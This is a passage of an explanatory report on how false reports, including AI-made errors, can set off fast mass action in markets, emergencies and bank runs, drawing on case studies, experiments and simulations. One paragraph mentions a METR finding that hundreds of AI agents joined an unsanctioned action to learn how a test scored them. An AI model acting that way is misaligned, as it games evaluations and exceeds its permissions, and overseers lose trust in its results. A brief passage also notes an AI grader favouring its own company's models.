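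But the models' explanations suggest that this wasn't good judgement. The models mostly calculated the asset's value from their own signal and ignored the earlier trades. In the June 2026 presentation of the results, Hansen and Lee (2026) report that following the crowd would have been the better choice in 37 percent of the models' decisions in that second version. When the prompt included guidance on making optimal decisions, the models disregarded their signal in 59 percent of cases, and most of those trades went with the crowd. A bank would probably give its own trading software similar guidance. A trivial change also affected the models' decisions. When red stood for good news and green for bad, the share of decisions that followed the signal fell from 99 to 51 percent.

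All four models are several generations old, but a bigger obstacle to applying the result here is that the experiment gave each trader a separate signal. A trader who ignores the crowd and relies on private information helps stabilise the market only if that information really is private. Agents that had all learned the same falsehood in training would each follow their own "signal" and sell together, without any herding. Hansen and Lee acknowledge the concern that widespread use of similar models could make markets move together, but leave it outside their study.

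In the *Machine Spirits* (2026) experiment, leading models that had valued an asset on its merits switched to following trends when they traded alongside trend-following agents. Testing one model on its own can therefore miss how a market full of them would behave. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026), another experiment, reports that AI agents' stated expectations translated more directly into trades than people's do. People in the persuasion experiments often changed their minds without acting on it, but agents may be more likely to act on a falsehood once they believe it.

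Agents can also affect one another outside markets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that hundreds of AI agents joined one unsanctioned action in July 2026. However, their reported motive was to learn how a test scored them, and flawed training data were not the reported cause.

A factual error could also spread among agents in a more ordinary way, through the files they share. Suppose a purchasing agent at a pharmacy chain mistakenly writes in one such file that regulators have withdrawn a tablet. A second agent reads the note and cancels the orders, and a third summarises both for the staff, who now see what look like three confirmations. Another model assigned to check the note might miss the error. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it marked wrong answers as right whenever it had made the same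 mistake. It also often graded models from its own company most generously. A checker from a different company would therefore be better, though it might not help much with errors that most good models share.

The review *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) lists reports in which the Bank for International Settlements, the OECD and the Financial Stability Board warn about reliance on a few outside suppliers and about machines at different institutions behaving alike. A bank can follow every rule about its own software without knowing that its rivals have bought the same model.

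## Have false reports already set off fast mass action?

False reports have already filled a city street and moved trillions of dollars in share value within minutes. The best-documented cases involve missing dates, human mistakes and careless publishing. They show how quickly people and software act on a falsehood and how much of the harm remains after a correction, but they provide little evidence about flawed training data.

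### One missing date: United Airlines, 2008

On the morning of 8 September 2008, shares in United Airlines' parent company lost about three-quarters of their value in three minutes. The cause was a *Chicago Tribune* article from December 2002, accurate when published, reporting that the company had filed for bankruptcy.

Early on Sunday the article had appeared in a list of popular business stories on the website of the *Sun-Sentinel*, a Florida newspaper with the same owner. domain-b's *Tribune blames Google for confusion over old UA report* (2008) reports that the owner's records show a single visit to the article at 1:00 a.m. Eastern time, which may have been enough at that hour to put it on the list.

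*Update on United Airlines story* (Cohen, 2008) gives Google's account. Google's crawler, a program that visits web pages to make them searchable, found no link to the article at 1:17 a.m. but found one at 1:36. The article had no dateline, the line that normally gives a newspaper story's place and date, but the page showed the current date above the article, and Google's software took that as the publication date. The first reader arrived from Google News three minutes after the crawler opened the article.

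On Monday an employee of a financial information firm searched for recent bankruptcies. According to The Register (2008), the search was "bankruptcy 2008". Including the year might look like a precaution against old news, but the search relied on the date that Google's software had assigned. The employee sent a summary to Bloomberg's subscription service, which many traders use. Carvalho, Klagge and Moench (2009), in *The Persistent Effects of a False News Shock*, reconstructed what followed:

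- 10:53 a.m.: The summary reaches Bloomberg. United's shares are trading at $11.85.
- 10:57: The price starts to fall sharply.
- 11:00: It reaches its low of $3.00.
- 11:03: A headline citing the article appears on Bloomberg News terminals.
- 11:07: The Nasdaq exchange halts trading. The price has already recovered to about $8.
- 11:16: Bloomberg posts a headline with United's denial.
- 11:29: Bloomberg explains that the story is from December 2002.
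- 12:30 p.m.: Trading resumes at about $11.25.

United's shares had recovered more than half of their fall before Bloomberg carried any denial. Some buyers may have thought $3 was cheap, but others may have read the article and noticed that it gave the share price as 97 cents, when the shares had opened that morning at around $12.

A trader who saw the story on Bloomberg could have then found it on Google News and the *Sun-Sentinel*'s website and counted three sources, even though all three depended on one page with the wrong date. A language model can make the same mistake because pretraining usually ignores dates.

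The correction didn't immediately restore United's share price. Carvalho and colleagues estimated what the shares would have been worth without the false report, using the wider stock market, other airline shares and the oil price. United's shares closed 11.2 percent down that day, were still unusually low after three trading sessions, and reached the estimated level only on the seventh day. Four other big US airlines, which the article wasn't about, fell by 26 to 32 percent at their lowest and closed 2.5 to 5.3 percent down.

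The researchers couldn't explain the slow recovery. They considered whether United was especially sensitive to worries about banks, since Lehman Brothers collapsed a week later, but adjusting for this made almost no difference. Their model accounts for only about 40 percent of the ordinary variation in United's share price, so the exact length of the recovery is uncertain.

The denial did not reverse sales already made at $3. But other investors had bought those shares, so much of the damage was a transfer from sellers to buyers.

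### A price that seemed to confirm a headline: the tariff pause, 2025

By 7 April 2025, US shares had been falling for days because of President Trump's new tariffs. At about 8:30 a.m. that day, a Fox News presenter asked Kevin Hassett, an economic adviser to the president, whether Trump would consider a 90-day pause. Hassett replied that the president would decide. Less than two hours later, a headline was circulating that quoted Hassett as saying Trump was considering a pause for every country except China.

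*Trump official didn't confirm a tariff pause, but markets rallied* (Czopek, 2025) traced how a false report of a tariff pause spread. The market began to climb at 10:09. The first known post on the social network X came at 10:11, from an account with fewer than 700 followers. At 10:13 an account called Walter Bloomberg, which has 850,000 followers and no connection with Bloomberg News, posted the same words. The television channel CNBC repeated the claim, and the news agency Reuters then ran a story based on CNBC's report. At 10:33 a CNBC correspondent reported that the White House press secretary had called the claim "fake news".

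Share prices rose and fell sharply in that time. Michigan Public's *How a false X post about pausing tariffs led to multitrillion-dollar market* (2025) puts the swing at $2.4 trillion between 10:08 and 10:18. Axios' *Markets lurch on false Trump tariff pause report* (2025) describes an 8 percent swing in about half an hour. Wealth Professional's *Fake headline sends Wall Street into US$2.4 trillion whiplash* cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that the headlines also triggered high-frequency trading, in which software buys and sells within fractions of a second.

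The owner of the Walter Bloomberg account told the *Journal* that the market's movement had made the headline seem credible. The smaller account said it had been repeating what the market was reacting to, and CNBC's presenters brought up the claim while trying to explain the rally. Buyers reacting to the headline were pushing up the price, which publishers then treated as a reason to trust the headline. This resembles the information cascade in the chemical leak example, with a rising price in place of neighbours leaving their homes.

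A reader could have found a warning almost at once. At 10:14 the website ForexLive pointed out that nobody knew where the headline had come from, and Czopek couldn't establish its origin either. But the claim was plausible, and on 9 April Trump did announce a 90-day delay of some tariffs for every country except China. Someone who bought on the false report and held for two days may have made money.

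### A warning that spread automatically: Hawaii, 2018

At 8:07 a.m. on Saturday 13 January 2018, phones, televisions and radios in Hawaii carried an official alert about an incoming ballistic missile. It told people to take shelter immediately and said this was not a drill.

Hawaii's emergency agency sent a false missile alert while running a drill during a change of shift. McGinnis (2018), in *Hawaii False Missile Alert*, told a Senate committee what her agency, the Federal Communications Commission, had learned. The recording that started the drill included the words "EXERCISE EXERCISE EXERCISE", but also "THIS IS NOT A DRILL". The employee who sent the alert later said he had believed the attack was real. Nobody else had to approve the message. Most broadcasters' equipment and the four national phone networks passed it on within seconds. The system isn't designed to let broadcasters or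 phone networks question an alert.

The Congressional Research Service's *Emergency Alerting* (2018) gives the agency's timeline for the correction:

- 8:10: Officials receive the alert on their own phones and begin to cancel it.
- 8:13: The state warning centre starts the process of stopping further transmission.
- 8:19: Tulsi Gabbard, a member of Congress, posts on Twitter that it is a false alarm.
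- 8:20: The agency posts the same on Facebook and Twitter.
- 8:45: The agency sends a correction through the alert system itself.

The agency had no plan for correcting a false alert. Officials spent part of the delay asking the federal government whether they could retract the alert, and learned that they didn't need permission.

According to *The Hawaii nuclear alert* (Gissing and Avci, 2018), people had reason to expect a strike within 12 to 15 minutes. The first corrections appeared on social media just before that period ended, but people didn't receive a correction on their phones until at least 23 minutes after it ended. By then, anyone who was going to do something desperate to survive would already have done it.

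Some of the harm outlasted the correction. UC Irvine's *Tweets show lingering fear after Hawaii’s false missile alert* reports a study of more than a million tweets that found many people's anxiety persisted for days. ScienceAlert, a science news site, mentions a man who had a heart attack on the beach, but a single press account isn't enough to show that the alert caused it. In *Public Health Emergency Risk Communication and Social Media Reactions*, Murthy, Krishna and colleagues (2019) analysed 14,530 original tweets from before and after the correction. Some people who tweeted after it asked how they could trust the next alert.

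### A parade without performers: Dublin, 2024

On Halloween night in 2024, thousands of people lined O'Connell Street in Dublin for a parade that nobody had organised. Connolly (2024) reports in *Thousands Turn Out For Hoax Halloween Parade In Dublin* that the event had attracted attention on Google and TikTok, and that the crowd disrupted tram services. People waited for about an hour, according to Al Bawaba's *AI hoax makes thousands show up in Dublin for non-existent Halloween event*. The police posted that there was no parade and asked everyone to go home.

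This is often described as a case of AI fooling a city. Euronews (2024) reported that a Pakistan-hosted website that publishes AI-generated news had made up the event. The Irish Post reported that the site's owner disputed this account, saying that the site used AI to help produce its content but also employed human writers, and that the listing wasn't a scam.

TweakTown's *AI fools thousands of people to show up* offers a simpler explanation, that someone on the website's team copied the previous year's notice into the 2024 calendar. The site's owner had an obvious reason to prefer an innocent mistake, and TweakTown isn't a strong source. However, BreakingNews.ie's *Huge crowd gathers on O'Connell Street for non-existent Halloween parade* (2024) confirms that the arts company Macnas held a Dublin parade around Halloween the year before. If that explanation is right, the error was much like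 the one in the United case, where true information also appeared under the wrong date.

### A false all-clear: the Pacific tsunami, 2025

In July 2025, a magnitude 8.8 earthquake off the Russian coast led to tsunami warnings around the Pacific, including one that Hawaii's authorities issued at 2:43 p.m. Grok, the chatbot built into X, told a user that the warning was over and Hawaii was safe. But the waves hadn't arrived, and the warning stayed in force until after 10:30 p.m., according to The Star's *US tech companies skewered over false tsunami information* (2025). Four minutes after one wrong answer, Grok correctly told another user that evacuations were under way. People also complained that Google's AI-written search summaries were wrong about the warnings.

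A news summary on Slashdot noted that the danger passed without major damage. It is hard to know how many people the chatbots misled, because the users who complained had spotted the errors, and someone who believed the all-clear and stayed on the beach would have had no reason to post about it.

This case differs from the others because the false statement encouraged people to do nothing. Staying put in a tsunami can be irreversible, because a person who learns the truth when the water arrives may no longer be able to leave.

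### The cases compared

| Case | What was false | Where the error arose | Who acted | Time to correction | What the correction couldn't undo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Airlines, 2008 | United had just filed for bankruptcy | Missing date on an old article | Traders | 19 minutes from the start of the fall | Sales at low prices, and a share price that took about a week to recover |
| Tariff pause, 2025 | An official said a pause was under consideration | Unknown source that distorted a real interview | Traders and trading software | 22 minutes from the first known post | Trades made during the swing |
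| Hawaii, 2018 | A missile was on its way | Human mistake and poor safeguards | Residents and visitors | 13 minutes on the agency's social media, 38 by phone alert | Days of anxiety and some loss of trust |
| Dublin, 2024 | A parade would take place | Probably a copied notice, possibly AI-written text | Thousands of spectators | The same evening | A wasted evening and delayed trams |
| Pacific tsunami, 2025 | Hawaii's warning was over | A chatbot's answer, cause unknown | Nobody, as far as is known | A correct answer to another user after 4 minutes | No known harm |

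Markets responded fastest, and their corrections were also fairly quick. But United's shares hit their low 16 minutes before the denial appeared, so a faster denial would have helped only if it had come within about three minutes.

### Has anyone traced a case to training data?

None of these five cases has been traced to a model's training data. Two happened before chatbots were in common use, and the tariff headline has no known author. The Dublin listing may have involved AI, but a copied notice explains it at least as well.

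The tsunami answers come closest, and they show why the question is difficult, since three different causes would produce the same false sentence. No model could have learned about that afternoon's warning in training, but Grok might have learned from accurate reports of earlier tsunamis, in which the authorities really had cancelled a warning for Hawaii. It might also have misread a recent post on X, or guessed.

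An error is easiest to trace when the model repeats a document almost word for word. *Report of the 1st Workshop on Generative AI and Law* (Cooper, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes this as memorisation, meaning that a model has encoded details of its training data and can produce text that closely resembles them. An investigator with access to the data can search for the matching passage. But a short claim, such as that regulators have withdrawn a tablet, may match thousands of pages or none, because the model can phrase it differently from its training data.

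Training also leaves no useful record of where a model learned an error. Cooper and colleagues point out that training treats the examples a model memorises the same way as those it doesn't, so nothing identifies them at the time. Finding a false page in the training data shows that the model could have learned the error there. To show that it did, researchers would have to train a second model without the page and compare the answers. They can do this with small models, but fully retraining a leading commercial model to explain one wrong answer would be extremely expensive.

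Much of the other evidence is private or disappears. An investigator would need the user's exact question, the version of the model, its hidden instructions and any documents it retrieved. Even with all of these, the investigator might get a different answer from the model.

For these reasons, the lack of a traced case is only weak evidence that flawed training data have never caused harm. If an error that a chatbot learned from its training data led a few dozen people to stop taking a medicine, their doctors might never learn that they had all asked the same chatbot. The lack of a traced case is stronger evidence against a large event, because if thousands of identical chatbot answers had started a disaster, there would probably be enough screenshots for somebody to notice.

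### Did people in Hawaii panic?

McGinnis told the Senate that the missile alert had caused "widespread panic". Holdeman (2019), in *Hawaii False Alarm Missile Attack Caused Panic — NOT!*, guessed that 100 out of 100 people on the US mainland would agree with her. He thought this belief came mostly from media images of people running from the beaches and conflicted with disaster research.

The main objection to the warning comes from disaster research, which generally finds that mass panic is rare and that people often respond too slowly to true warnings. If so, a false statement from a chatbot is unlikely to make a whole city suddenly flee in panic.

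A survey of Hawaii's residents supports the objection. According to the University of Georgia's *Don't panic*, most respondents didn't take shelter immediately, even though the alert told them to. They first looked for more information and checked what other people were doing, which disaster researchers call milling. Respondents turned to news outlets and social media, and 16 percent said they had seen and shared Gabbard's message that the alert was false.

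Gissing and Avci found somewhat different results in media interviews with 207 people who had experienced the alert. They counted 136 who took some protective action, which they defined broadly enough to include phoning relatives. Only 43 described trying to shelter in the building they were in, and 15 tried to leave a building to shelter elsewhere. Another 16 did nothing, in some cases because they hadn't heard any sirens. The researchers estimated that 64 people may not have tried to check the warning.

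Neither sample represents Hawaii as a whole. The survey's respondents were volunteers who had heard about it through social media and email, so they may have been unusually likely to look things up online. Gissing and Avci's paper hadn't been peer reviewed. Journalists may prefer to interview people with dramatic stories, but even among the people they interviewed, 51 described themselves as fearful and only 21 as panicked, and people who feel panicked don't necessarily behave recklessly.

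Milling, or checking other sources before acting, helped in Hawaii because the silent sirens and Gabbard's message gave people independent reasons to doubt the alert. Checking a chatbot's false claim with a second chatbot that shared the error would not give them such a reason.

The warning about AI also holds if people stay calm, as long as many of them act on the same false belief. At Mount Agung, a volcano in Bali, officials raised the alert level quickly in September 2017 while false reports circulated that an eruption was imminent. *The 2017–19 activity at Mount Agung in Bali (Indonesia)* reports that about 70,000 people were supposed to evacuate, and that more than 70,000 others left villages outside the recommended zone. People sat in traffic for tens of hours, and some sold their livestock at a loss, which a later correction couldn't reverse.

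False reports were only one cause of the extra evacuation. Some people decided to leave based on what had happened in the 1963 eruption. The official alerts were also real, and the volcano later erupted. Still, the case shows that a frightened population can take disruptive action on a large scale, over days, when a danger is believable and people have somewhere to go.

People's slow response to true warnings also makes some falsehoods more dangerous. A false all-clear gives people who were already hesitating a reason to stay. It can do this without a crowd forming or persuading anyone to do anything unusual, so the evidence against mass panic isn't reassuring in a case like the tsunami.

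### Why markets move faster than crowds

People in Hawaii spent minutes checking a warning that, if true, could have meant their deaths. Traders drove United's shares down by three-quarters in less time than that, partly because selling a share takes a fraction of a second and evacuating a family takes much longer, but also because traders have more to lose by checking.

*Buy the Rumor, Sell the News* (2026) examined 4.57 million news articles about roughly 3,000 US companies. When an article reported a rumour, the share price moved mostly around the time of the rumour, and little further when a later article followed it up. A trader who waits for confirmation therefore usually misses the move. Across all good and bad news, the price change by the end of publication day was 2.8 times the change that remained twenty days later, so nearly two-thirds of it faded. These are averages for ordinary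 news, most of which is presumably true.

A trader can have good reason to buy on a headline that is probably false. Suppose, using invented figures, that a true headline would raise the market by 8 percent, and that a trader who buys at once would lose 1 percent by selling after a denial. If the headline has only a 20 percent chance of being true, the average result is 0.2 × 8 − 0.8 × 1, a gain of 0.8 percent. Buying is profitable on average whenever the chance is above one in nine. But if everybody tries to sell at the same moment and the loss grows to 4 percent, a trader who buys with the same 20 percent chance loses 1.6 percent on average.

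A trader doesn't have to believe a headline to act on it if other people are likely to buy because of it. A few traders can also move a price that everyone else then sees, whereas a city empties only if most of its residents decide to leave.

Markets also let doubters counteract a false report. Someone who recognised the United story as old could profit by buying at $3, and each purchase helped raise the price. A Hawaii resident who doubted the alert could reassure the neighbours but had no comparable way to counteract strangers' actions. Bank customers can move money in seconds and may lose it by waiting, as customers of Silicon Valley Bank feared in 2023, but a customer who knows that a rumour is false earns nothing by making a deposit.

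## Could AI-made falsehoods start a bank run?

A customer who knows that a rumour about a bank is false may still have good reason to withdraw their money, because the rumour can ruin the bank if enough other customers act on it. Economists worked this out in the early 1980s. The evidence on AI-made rumours consists mainly of an opinion poll and computer simulations, and it concerns people who use AI to deceive on purpose rather than models that repeat errors in their training data.

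### Why it can pay to run from a healthy bank

A bank lends out most of its customers' deposits. Borrowers take years to repay, and a bank that sells its loans in a hurry usually gets less than they are worth. Yet customers can withdraw their money on any day. Diamond and Dybvig (1983) showed in *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* that this mismatch is both useful and dangerous. People don't know in advance when they will need their savings, so they benefit from a bank that can pay the few who need money early. But the bank can do this only while everyone else is willing to wait.

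Suppose 100 depositors have £1 each in a bank. If the bank holds its loans until the borrowers repay, it will receive £120, which is enough to repay everyone. If it sold the loans today, it would get only £60. To pay out £1 today, it must therefore sell loans that would have brought in £2.

| Number who withdraw today | What each of them gets | What each person who waits gets |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | £1 | £1 |
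| 20 | £1 | £1 |
| 30 | £1 | 86p |
| 40 | £1 | 67p |
| 50 | £1 | 40p |
| 60 | £1 | Nothing |
| 100 | £1 for the first 60 in the queue, nothing for the other 40 | – |

A depositor loses nothing by waiting if they expect 20 or fewer withdrawals, but does better to withdraw if they expect more. Once 60 people have withdrawn, nothing is left for the rest. The threshold of 20 comes from the bank's £20 cushion. If the loans would bring in exactly £100, a single forced sale would leave slightly less than £1 for each person who waited.

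Two outcomes are therefore stable. If everyone expects calm, waiting is sensible and the bank survives. If everyone expects a run, joining it gives each person a 60 percent chance of £1, while waiting gives them nothing. Diamond and Dybvig point out that almost anything could shift people from one expectation to the other, including a bad earnings report, a run at another bank or even sunspots, so the trigger doesn't have to concern the bank's condition.

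A falsehood does have to be public to start a run. Diamond (2007), in *Banks and Liquidity Creation*, gives the example of a bank with 100 depositors, of whom 25 need their money early. At the example's interest rates, the other 75 should join a run only if they expect more than 56 withdrawals in total, so they would have to believe that at least 32 of the patient depositors were leaving too. A slight doubt about the bank wouldn't convince them of that. Diamond argues that a run needs something that nearly all depositors see and believe the others see. A newspaper story could be enough even if many readers know it's inaccurate, since they may expect everyone else to withdraw. This also makes a denial harder to get right, because the bank has to convince its customers and they have to know that the other customers are convinced.

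Deposit insurance gives insured customers no reason to join a run, because they get their money whatever the others do. In the model, a guarantee that people trust prevents the run, so it never has to pay out. A bank can also stop a run by refusing further withdrawals once the usual number of people have taken their money. But if more people than usual need money that day, some of them can't get it.

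Some of the damage is permanent. In the example, a full run turns £120 of future repayments into £60 today. Part of the difference may be a transfer, as it was with United's shares, because whoever buys the loans cheaply will collect the repayments. Diamond and Dybvig were more concerned about banks calling in loans early, which forces borrowers to abandon productive projects. Proving the rumour false a week later wouldn't restart a project, such as a half-built factory, that had already lost its funding.

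### Silicon Valley Bank

In March 2023, depositors withdrew $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank in 24 hours, according to a Reuters report in the Cyprus Mail. The bank served technology start-ups and their investors, many of whom knew one another and urged each other online to pull their money out.

Their alarm had a factual basis. The bank had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost market value as interest rates rose. On 8 March it announced a loss of about $1.8 billion on bonds it had sold, along with a plan to raise new capital. Most of its deposits were above the $250,000 limit for US deposit insurance. Customers had good reason to leave because the bank was weak and other uninsured customers were likely to leave first. Regulators closed the bank on 10 March.

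It's harder to say how much social media added. A commentary on Lawfare, a website about law and national security, notes that spikes in internet searches matched depositors' behaviour, and that share prices fell more sharply at banks with more online discussion. The biggest global banks didn't show this pattern. But worried customers search more, and people talk more about banks that are already in trouble, so the online activity could have been partly a result of the crisis.

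*Social Contagion and Bank Runs* (2026) uses a simulation to try to separate the effect of online contact from that of a bank's financial condition, which nobody can do with the real events of March 2023. A language model decides whether each simulated depositor withdraws or stays, and can also write a post for others to read. The researchers based the network of contacts on Twitter activity from that month. They varied how closely a bank's customers were connected while keeping its financial condition the same. Closer connections made a wave of withdrawals more likely, and faster. This supports the idea that online contact can speed up a run without any worse news about the bank. However, the researchers designed the depositors to give some weight to what others were saying, so an effect in that direction isn't surprising.

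The collapse is good evidence that customers can empty a bank within a day or two, but that bank had large losses and uninsured deposits, so it's weak evidence that a false story could do the same to a bank without them.

### A million pounds for £10?

Say No to Disinfo, a UK research company, and Fenimore Harper, a communications firm, estimated in a study published in February 2025 that £10 of social media advertising could move up to £1 million of deposits. This is the most widely reported figure on AI and bank runs.

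The two organisations used generative AI to produce false headlines and posts. CSO Online's *AI can kill banks* quotes them as saying the headlines played on existing fears, with the key message that customers' funds were not safe. They showed such material to 500 people in the UK. Tech Monitor reports that 168 of them (33.6 percent) were then "extremely likely" to move their money and 136 (27.2 percent) were "somewhat likely" to.

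From these answers, the study projected that 1,000 adverts would lead at least 405 people to move their money. My guess is that it counted 80 percent of the "extremely likely" group and half of the "somewhat likely" group, which gives 405. Multiplying 405 by the average UK balance of £8,267 gives £3.3 million. The study raised this to £10.7 million to allow for people sharing the story. At the same average balance, nearly 1,300 people would have to move their money to reach that total, more than the 1,000 who would have seen the adverts.

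The headline figure is that spending £10 on adverts could move £1 million. Moving that much takes 121 people with average balances, and if 405 in every 1,000 viewers respond, the advert has to reach about 300 people. That works out at about 3p per view, which isn't absurd. But the assumption that four in ten viewers will move their money is doubtful. If one in 1,000 did so, £10 would move about £2,500.

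The estimate has other weaknesses. It assumes that people scrolling past an advert react like poll respondents asked to look at it. It also assumes that those who respond have average balances, that they move all their money and that no correction reaches them first. Finally, it adds up money from customers of different banks. If 405 customers spread across ten banks each move £8,267, no bank is in danger, and most of the money probably ends up at another of the ten.

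If the £10 figure is taken literally, about £340,000 of adverts could move as much money as customers withdrew from Silicon Valley Bank in one day. About four million people with average balances would have to move their money.

Press reports also disagree about how many people were likely to share the material. The ABA Banking Journal's *Study suggests AI-generated ‘fake news’ could harm banks* (2025) gives roughly 80 percent, while Fabbri's *AI Misinformation Could Lead To Mass Bank Withdrawals* gives 60 percent. The higher figure is probably right. Fabbri may have used the figure for people who were likely to move their money, which was 60.8 percent. Fabbri also reports that $90 to $150 could shift £150 million, which is more than ten times the headline rate.

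### What the poll measured

The poll measured stated intentions, which people may not act on because moving an account takes some effort and may mean missed bills. In the petition experiments, a message's effect on people's attitudes was a poor guide to its effect on their behaviour, and there is no obvious reason to expect answers to a hypothetical question about a bank to predict behaviour any better.

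None of the press reports mentions a control group. Without one, we can't tell how many people would have given the same answer after reading a harmless article or a true story about a bank's falling profits. Some people also agree with whatever a survey seems to suggest.

Deposit insurance is another reason for doubt. At the time it covered £85,000 per person at each UK bank, about ten times the average balance in the study, so most of the people who said they would move their money had little to lose by leaving it. If they didn't know about the insurance, or didn't want to wait for a payout, the danger is real. But they may also have answered without much thought.

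The study's researchers have a professional interest in the subject, and Tech Monitor reports that they urged banks to invest in disinformation specialists and real-time monitoring of social media. That doesn't make their numbers wrong. Their other work includes Fenimore Harper's *43% of Meta Ads about Starmer Contain Harmful Disinformation*, which counted 259 such adverts in the month after an election. Meta's own data put the adverts' combined reach at up to 891,834 people. So false financial adverts do get past a large platform's checks and reach a large audience. An independent group would need to use a control group to test whether that audience would then empty its accounts.

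*AI-Driven Fake News Could Trigger Bank Runs, UK Study Warns* (2025), an entry in the OECD's monitor of AI harms, classifies the UK study as a "hazard" rather than an "incident" because no bank run had taken place.

### Simulated depositors and real answers

In a better-designed survey, *Bank Run, Interrupted*, the economist Sophia Kazinnik (2024) had a language model answer questions about a bank run while playing people of different ages, incomes and levels of education. The paper's later version, accepted by *Management Science*, compares the model's answers with those of real people and feeds them into a simulation of how a run spreads.

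The *Online Appendix for “Bank Run, Interrupted”* gives the survey in full. In March 2025, 1,200 Americans imagined that they had just heard about a run on a local bank that wasn't theirs. A popular user had posted that US banks were in trouble and that people should get their money out on Monday. The participants had some uninsured deposits at their own bank. They were then randomly assigned to one of eight groups:

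- no further information
- a friend who had withdrawn money from the same bank
- a formal email from the bank, which mentioned its financial strength and its audits
- a short, informal text from a contact at the bank
- a headline in which the president called US banks stable and secure
- a similar headline about the chairman of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank
- a post from a regional Reserve Bank about the damage that bank runs did in the Great Depression
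- a headline about mild November weather, which served as a placebo

Each person then chose whether to withdraw and explained why. The placebo shows how many people would withdraw after reading something irrelevant, a baseline the UK poll seems to have lacked.

Kazinnik found that direct, personal messages from the bank substantially reduced people's intention to withdraw when they combined strong reassurance with "explicit survival clauses", presumably plain statements that the bank will stay in business. The evidence for this combination comes from the model, which Kazinnik used to test many variations in tone and content after checking its answers against the human ones.

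The written explanations show how reassurance can fail. One person who decided to withdraw thought a news article and a tweet together were no coincidence. The only articles in the survey were the two official reassurances, the piece about the Great Depression and the weather report. Another person decided to keep their money in the bank because they believed the government nearly always covers uninsured deposits in the end. US authorities had done that for Silicon Valley Bank's customers two years earlier, and remembering this may now help calm people.

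Kazinnik simulated a spreading run by connecting 600 artificial depositors, each with about eight neighbours. In each round, some depositors become active, receive information about the bank and see what share of their neighbours have withdrawn. Their belief that they should withdraw grows with that share, and they act according to a personal threshold, much like the households in Granovetter's model. The simulation stops when two rounds pass without a change, or after 30 rounds.

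In the simulation, only the effect of each message comes from the survey work and varies between runs. Kazinnik set the rest in advance, including how strongly people react to their neighbours. The simulation can suggest which message works best under the same assumptions, but it can't predict how many customers would withdraw their money from a real bank.

The human survey has limits too. With about 150 people in each group, a difference of less than about 11 percentage points between two groups could easily be due to chance. Only 1 percent of the participants hadn't finished high school, compared with 12 percent of Americans and a quarter of the simulated people.

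Simulated people can't lose money, see a queue outside a branch or get a frightened call from a business partner. The model was presumably trained on many accounts of bank runs, including Silicon Valley Bank's, so it may be good at reproducing what people say about runs without predicting what they would do in a new one. Comparing its answers with those of real people catches some mistakes, but those people were also responding to an imaginary crisis, so agreement only shows that the model can predict what people say they would do.

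### What financial regulators have warned about

In November 2024 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation among the G20 countries, warned that people could set off sudden crises by using generative AI to produce and spread lies. The Board's examples included bank runs and flash crashes (very sudden falls in market prices), according to the Reuters report in the Cyprus Mail.

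Later assessments cover a wider range of threats. In a November speech, the ECB (2025), the euro area's central bank, listed disinformation alongside cyberattacks, sabotage and economic coercion as "hybrid threats" to banks. The speaker argued that supervisors had come to expect some risks they once considered very unlikely. In the UK, the FCA, which regulates the conduct of financial firms, expects in its *Emerging Technology Horizon Scan 2026* (2026) that live deepfakes, synthetic identities and coordinated cyberattacks will be able to damage consumers' trust in financial services.

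According to the consultancy KPMG (2026), the Bank of England's July 2026 report treats resilience to AI problems as a matter of financial stability. KPMG agrees, and says that more than nine in ten banking executives believe they could withstand a large-scale AI disruption, although around half have tested for one only once and more than a quarter have never done so. Such a disruption could simply mean that the AI systems a bank depends on stop working, so these figures are weak evidence of how banks would cope with a rumour.

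These statements show that regulators take the possibility seriously, but not how likely it is. Part of a regulator's job is to warn about events that may never happen. Banks sound calmer. Woody Malouf, head of financial crime at the app-based bank Revolut, told Reuters that an event like the one in the UK study was unlikely but possible.

### If a chatbot wrongly said that a bank was failing

In the UK study, someone chooses a target, writes the lie and pays to spread it. A chatbot could wrongly tell customers that their bank was failing without anyone planning it, though the claim would reach only people who asked. The error might come from old articles about a crisis that the bank survived, or from confusion with a failed bank of a similar name.

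On an ordinary day, few customers would ask a chatbot about their bank. Suppose a bank has two million customers with an average balance of £8,267, and one in 1,000 asks about it in a given week. If all of them got the wrong answer and withdrew everything, the bank would lose £16.5 million, or 0.1 percent of its £16.5 billion in deposits, and might not notice. If a rumour were already spreading and one customer in five asked and did the same, they would withdraw £3.3 billion. That is a fifth of deposits, which is the tipping point in the example with 100 depositors, though the share would be different at a real bank.

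A chatbot's answers are also private, so they are less likely to start a run than a newspaper story. Diamond argues that people who know a story is false may still run because they can see that everyone else has read it. Customers who get a warning from a chatbot don't know whether anyone else got the same one. Those who believe it may still withdraw their money because they think the bank is failing, but those who doubt it have little reason to expect a run. Once people post screenshots of the answer, the error works like any other public rumour, but is more convincing because it comes from several people who seem to have checked for themselves.

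Privacy would also make the cause harder to find. Banks that follow the UK study's advice would be watching social media for false stories, so they might see withdrawals rise without finding a rumour to explain them. They might then publish a general denial that didn't address what customers had read.

Software that moves money by itself could remove some of these limits. Fintech Takes, a newsletter on financial technology, imagines AI agents that manage companies' large, uninsured deposits under instructions to minimise the risk of loss. Each agent would assess the bank separately and move the money when the risk rose. Many might do so at once, because most would run on the same few models. The newsletter's example involves true information about a troubled bank, but the agents could react in the same way to a shared error, without waiting for a screenshot.

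Chatbots could also help prevent a run. Many frightened customers would ask one whether their money was safe, and for most people with ordinary savings the correct answer is that deposit insurance covers all of it. If the model got that right, it would give the same reassurance to everyone who asked, including people who ignore their bank's emails.

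## What happens when governments and armed forces act on false information?

A bank run needs thousands of customers to make the same decision. A government can affect as many people with one decision, because officials can apply a mistaken rule to everyone on a list and enforce it by law. The people on the list don't have to believe the false information, so belief and mass action, the third and fourth links in the chain, become almost a single step.

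### Debts calculated from an average

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015 and expanded in 2016, looked for welfare recipients who had under-reported their earnings. Benefits depended on a person's earnings in each fortnight, but the scheme's software took yearly totals from the tax office, divided them by 26, and compared the result with what the person had declared. If the person couldn't explain the difference, which often required payslips from years before, the government demanded the money back.

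Suppose a student earns A$13,000 in the first half of the tax year, then claims benefits for the second half, when she earns nothing and truthfully reports no income. The software spreads her earnings evenly over the year, at A$500 a fortnight, so she appears to have hidden A$6,500 over the 13 fortnights she claimed benefits. Every figure the government holds about her is accurate, and the falsehood comes entirely from the averaging.

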